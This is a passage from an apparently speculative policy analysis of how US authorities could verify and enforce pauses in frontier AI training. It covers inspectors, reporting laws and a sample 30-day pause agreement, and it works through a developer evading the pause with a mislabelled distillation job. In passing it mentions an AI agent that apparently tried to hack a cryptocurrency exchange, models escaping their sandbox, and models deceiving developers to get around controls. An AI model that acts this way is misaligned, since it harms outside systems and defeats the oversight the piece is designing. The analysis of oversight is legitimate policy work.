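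*Resident inspectors* could combine all these kinds of evidence and ask questions the same day. Johnson reports that Anthropic already gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Evaluators like these could probably confirm that a large pretraining run had not started. They would find it harder to rule out a small run among thousands of legitimate jobs, and a company that invited them voluntarily could ask them to leave.

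Outsiders sometimes find evidence without any access. In September the research firm Transluce AI reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th, according to Kahn. Outsiders can find such evidence only if a model leaves traces outside the company, and a secret training run would normally leave none.

### Duties to report and powers to halt

American authorities can demand a fair amount of information about frontier models, but no law clearly lets them stop a training run.

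| Law or power | What officials can learn | Can they halt training? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; safety incidents within 72 hours | No; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
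| Federal export controls | Whatever a company discloses to get a licence | Not directly; a ban on access by foreign staff could slow training |
| Defense Production Act | Answers to official surveys of industry | Not clearly; Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies |
| White House framework for new models | Test results and access logs, if the developer takes part | No; it is voluntary |

The reporting duties have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably did not have to report an agent's questions to a public chatbot.

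The closest SB 53 comes to a power to halt training is its requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks. If a framework promised a pause at a certain threshold, a developer that trained past it could be breaking the law. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but no regulator has to approve the framework, and the developer can change it. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

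New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban, which applied to release and not to training.

In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The act also lets a president require companies to put government orders ahead of private ones. An administration might try to use this power to stop a training run by filling the developer's data centres with government work, but a court could well find that Congress never intended this.

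A developer that announced a pause and secretly kept training would be in more legal trouble than one that openly refused. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if a false statement about its next model misled them. These rules make a precise public announcement more credible than a private assurance, though they don't require anyone to pause.

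Officials in Washington could also use their power over releases to influence training. They could tell a developer that if it continued a run, it would probably receive an export-control letter when it tried to sell the result. This threat would work on a company training a model mainly for customers, but much less well on one that wanted the model for its own research, since an American company can profit from a model for months without exporting it.

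A power to halt training, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would close this gap. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was warranted. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission restrict models on the market, though how far the Act applies to research before release is disputed.

### An illustrative agreement for a 30-day pause

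The agreement below is a made-up example. It assumes that Congress has created an agency that can halt training for 30 days, a power no American agency now has.

| Term | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agency may request a pause if it has evidence that a model in training or testing entered an outside computer system without permission. It sends a signed letter with its evidence, and the developer replies within 24 hours. |
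| Scope | Within six hours of accepting, the developer stops all training of the named model, copies of it and any model that learns from its output. Staff and automated agents stop using those models. The developer starts no other training run above 10^25 operations. These terms cover rented chips, affiliates and contractors. |
| Exceptions | Products already on sale stay available. The developer may investigate the incident and test repairs without internet access, in jobs that the inspectors approve beforehand. |
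| Proof | Two resident inspectors receive all job records and a digital fingerprint of every saved model. Each day they examine a random tenth of the jobs. Cloud providers confirm total chip use, and staff may speak to the inspectors in private. |
| Publication | Within 24 hours of acceptance, the agency publishes its letter, the reply and the end date, without details that would help attackers. The inspectors publish their findings within a week of the end. |
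| End | The pause ends after 30 days, or earlier if an independent tester confirms that the developer has closed the route the model used. Only a formal order with reasons can extend it. |
| Refusal or breach | If the developer refuses or does not reply, the agency orders the same pause, and a judge reviews the order within seven days. If the developer accepts, its acceptance has the force of that order. After a breach it pays a daily fine and deletes whatever it trained. |

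The end condition is adapted from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause. In it, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The agreement adds a tester from outside the company.

Suppose a developer accepts these terms but tries to evade them. It stops the named model, then uses thousands of that model's saved answers to train a smaller one, labelling the work "customer support tuning". The fingerprints of the named model still match, and the chip totals add up because the job is recorded under a false description. The scope clearly forbids this, but it is hard to detect.

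If the team starts one such job a day for 20 days, and the inspectors recognise any they examine, they have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. The chance falls to 10% if the team does everything in a single long job that the inspectors sample only once. The inspectors should therefore examine every job above a certain size and sample only the small ones. Even then, they might miss a single small job unless an employee told them about it.

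Now suppose the trigger is a false alarm. The developer's monitoring shows an agent inside what looks like another company's server, the agency asks for a pause, and the developer accepts. Four days later, the inspectors discover that the server was a decoy the developer's own security team built inside the sandbox. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so the mistake has cost up to $19 million. The full 30-day pause would cost up to $144 million.

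The agreement handles this badly because it allows the pause to end early only when a tester confirms that the developer has closed the model's escape route, and here there was no escape route to close. It needs another clause that ends the pause within 24 hours and requires the agency to publish a correction if the inspectors find that the trigger did not occur. Without that clause, engineers who saw an ambiguous alert would have a strong reason not to tell the agency.
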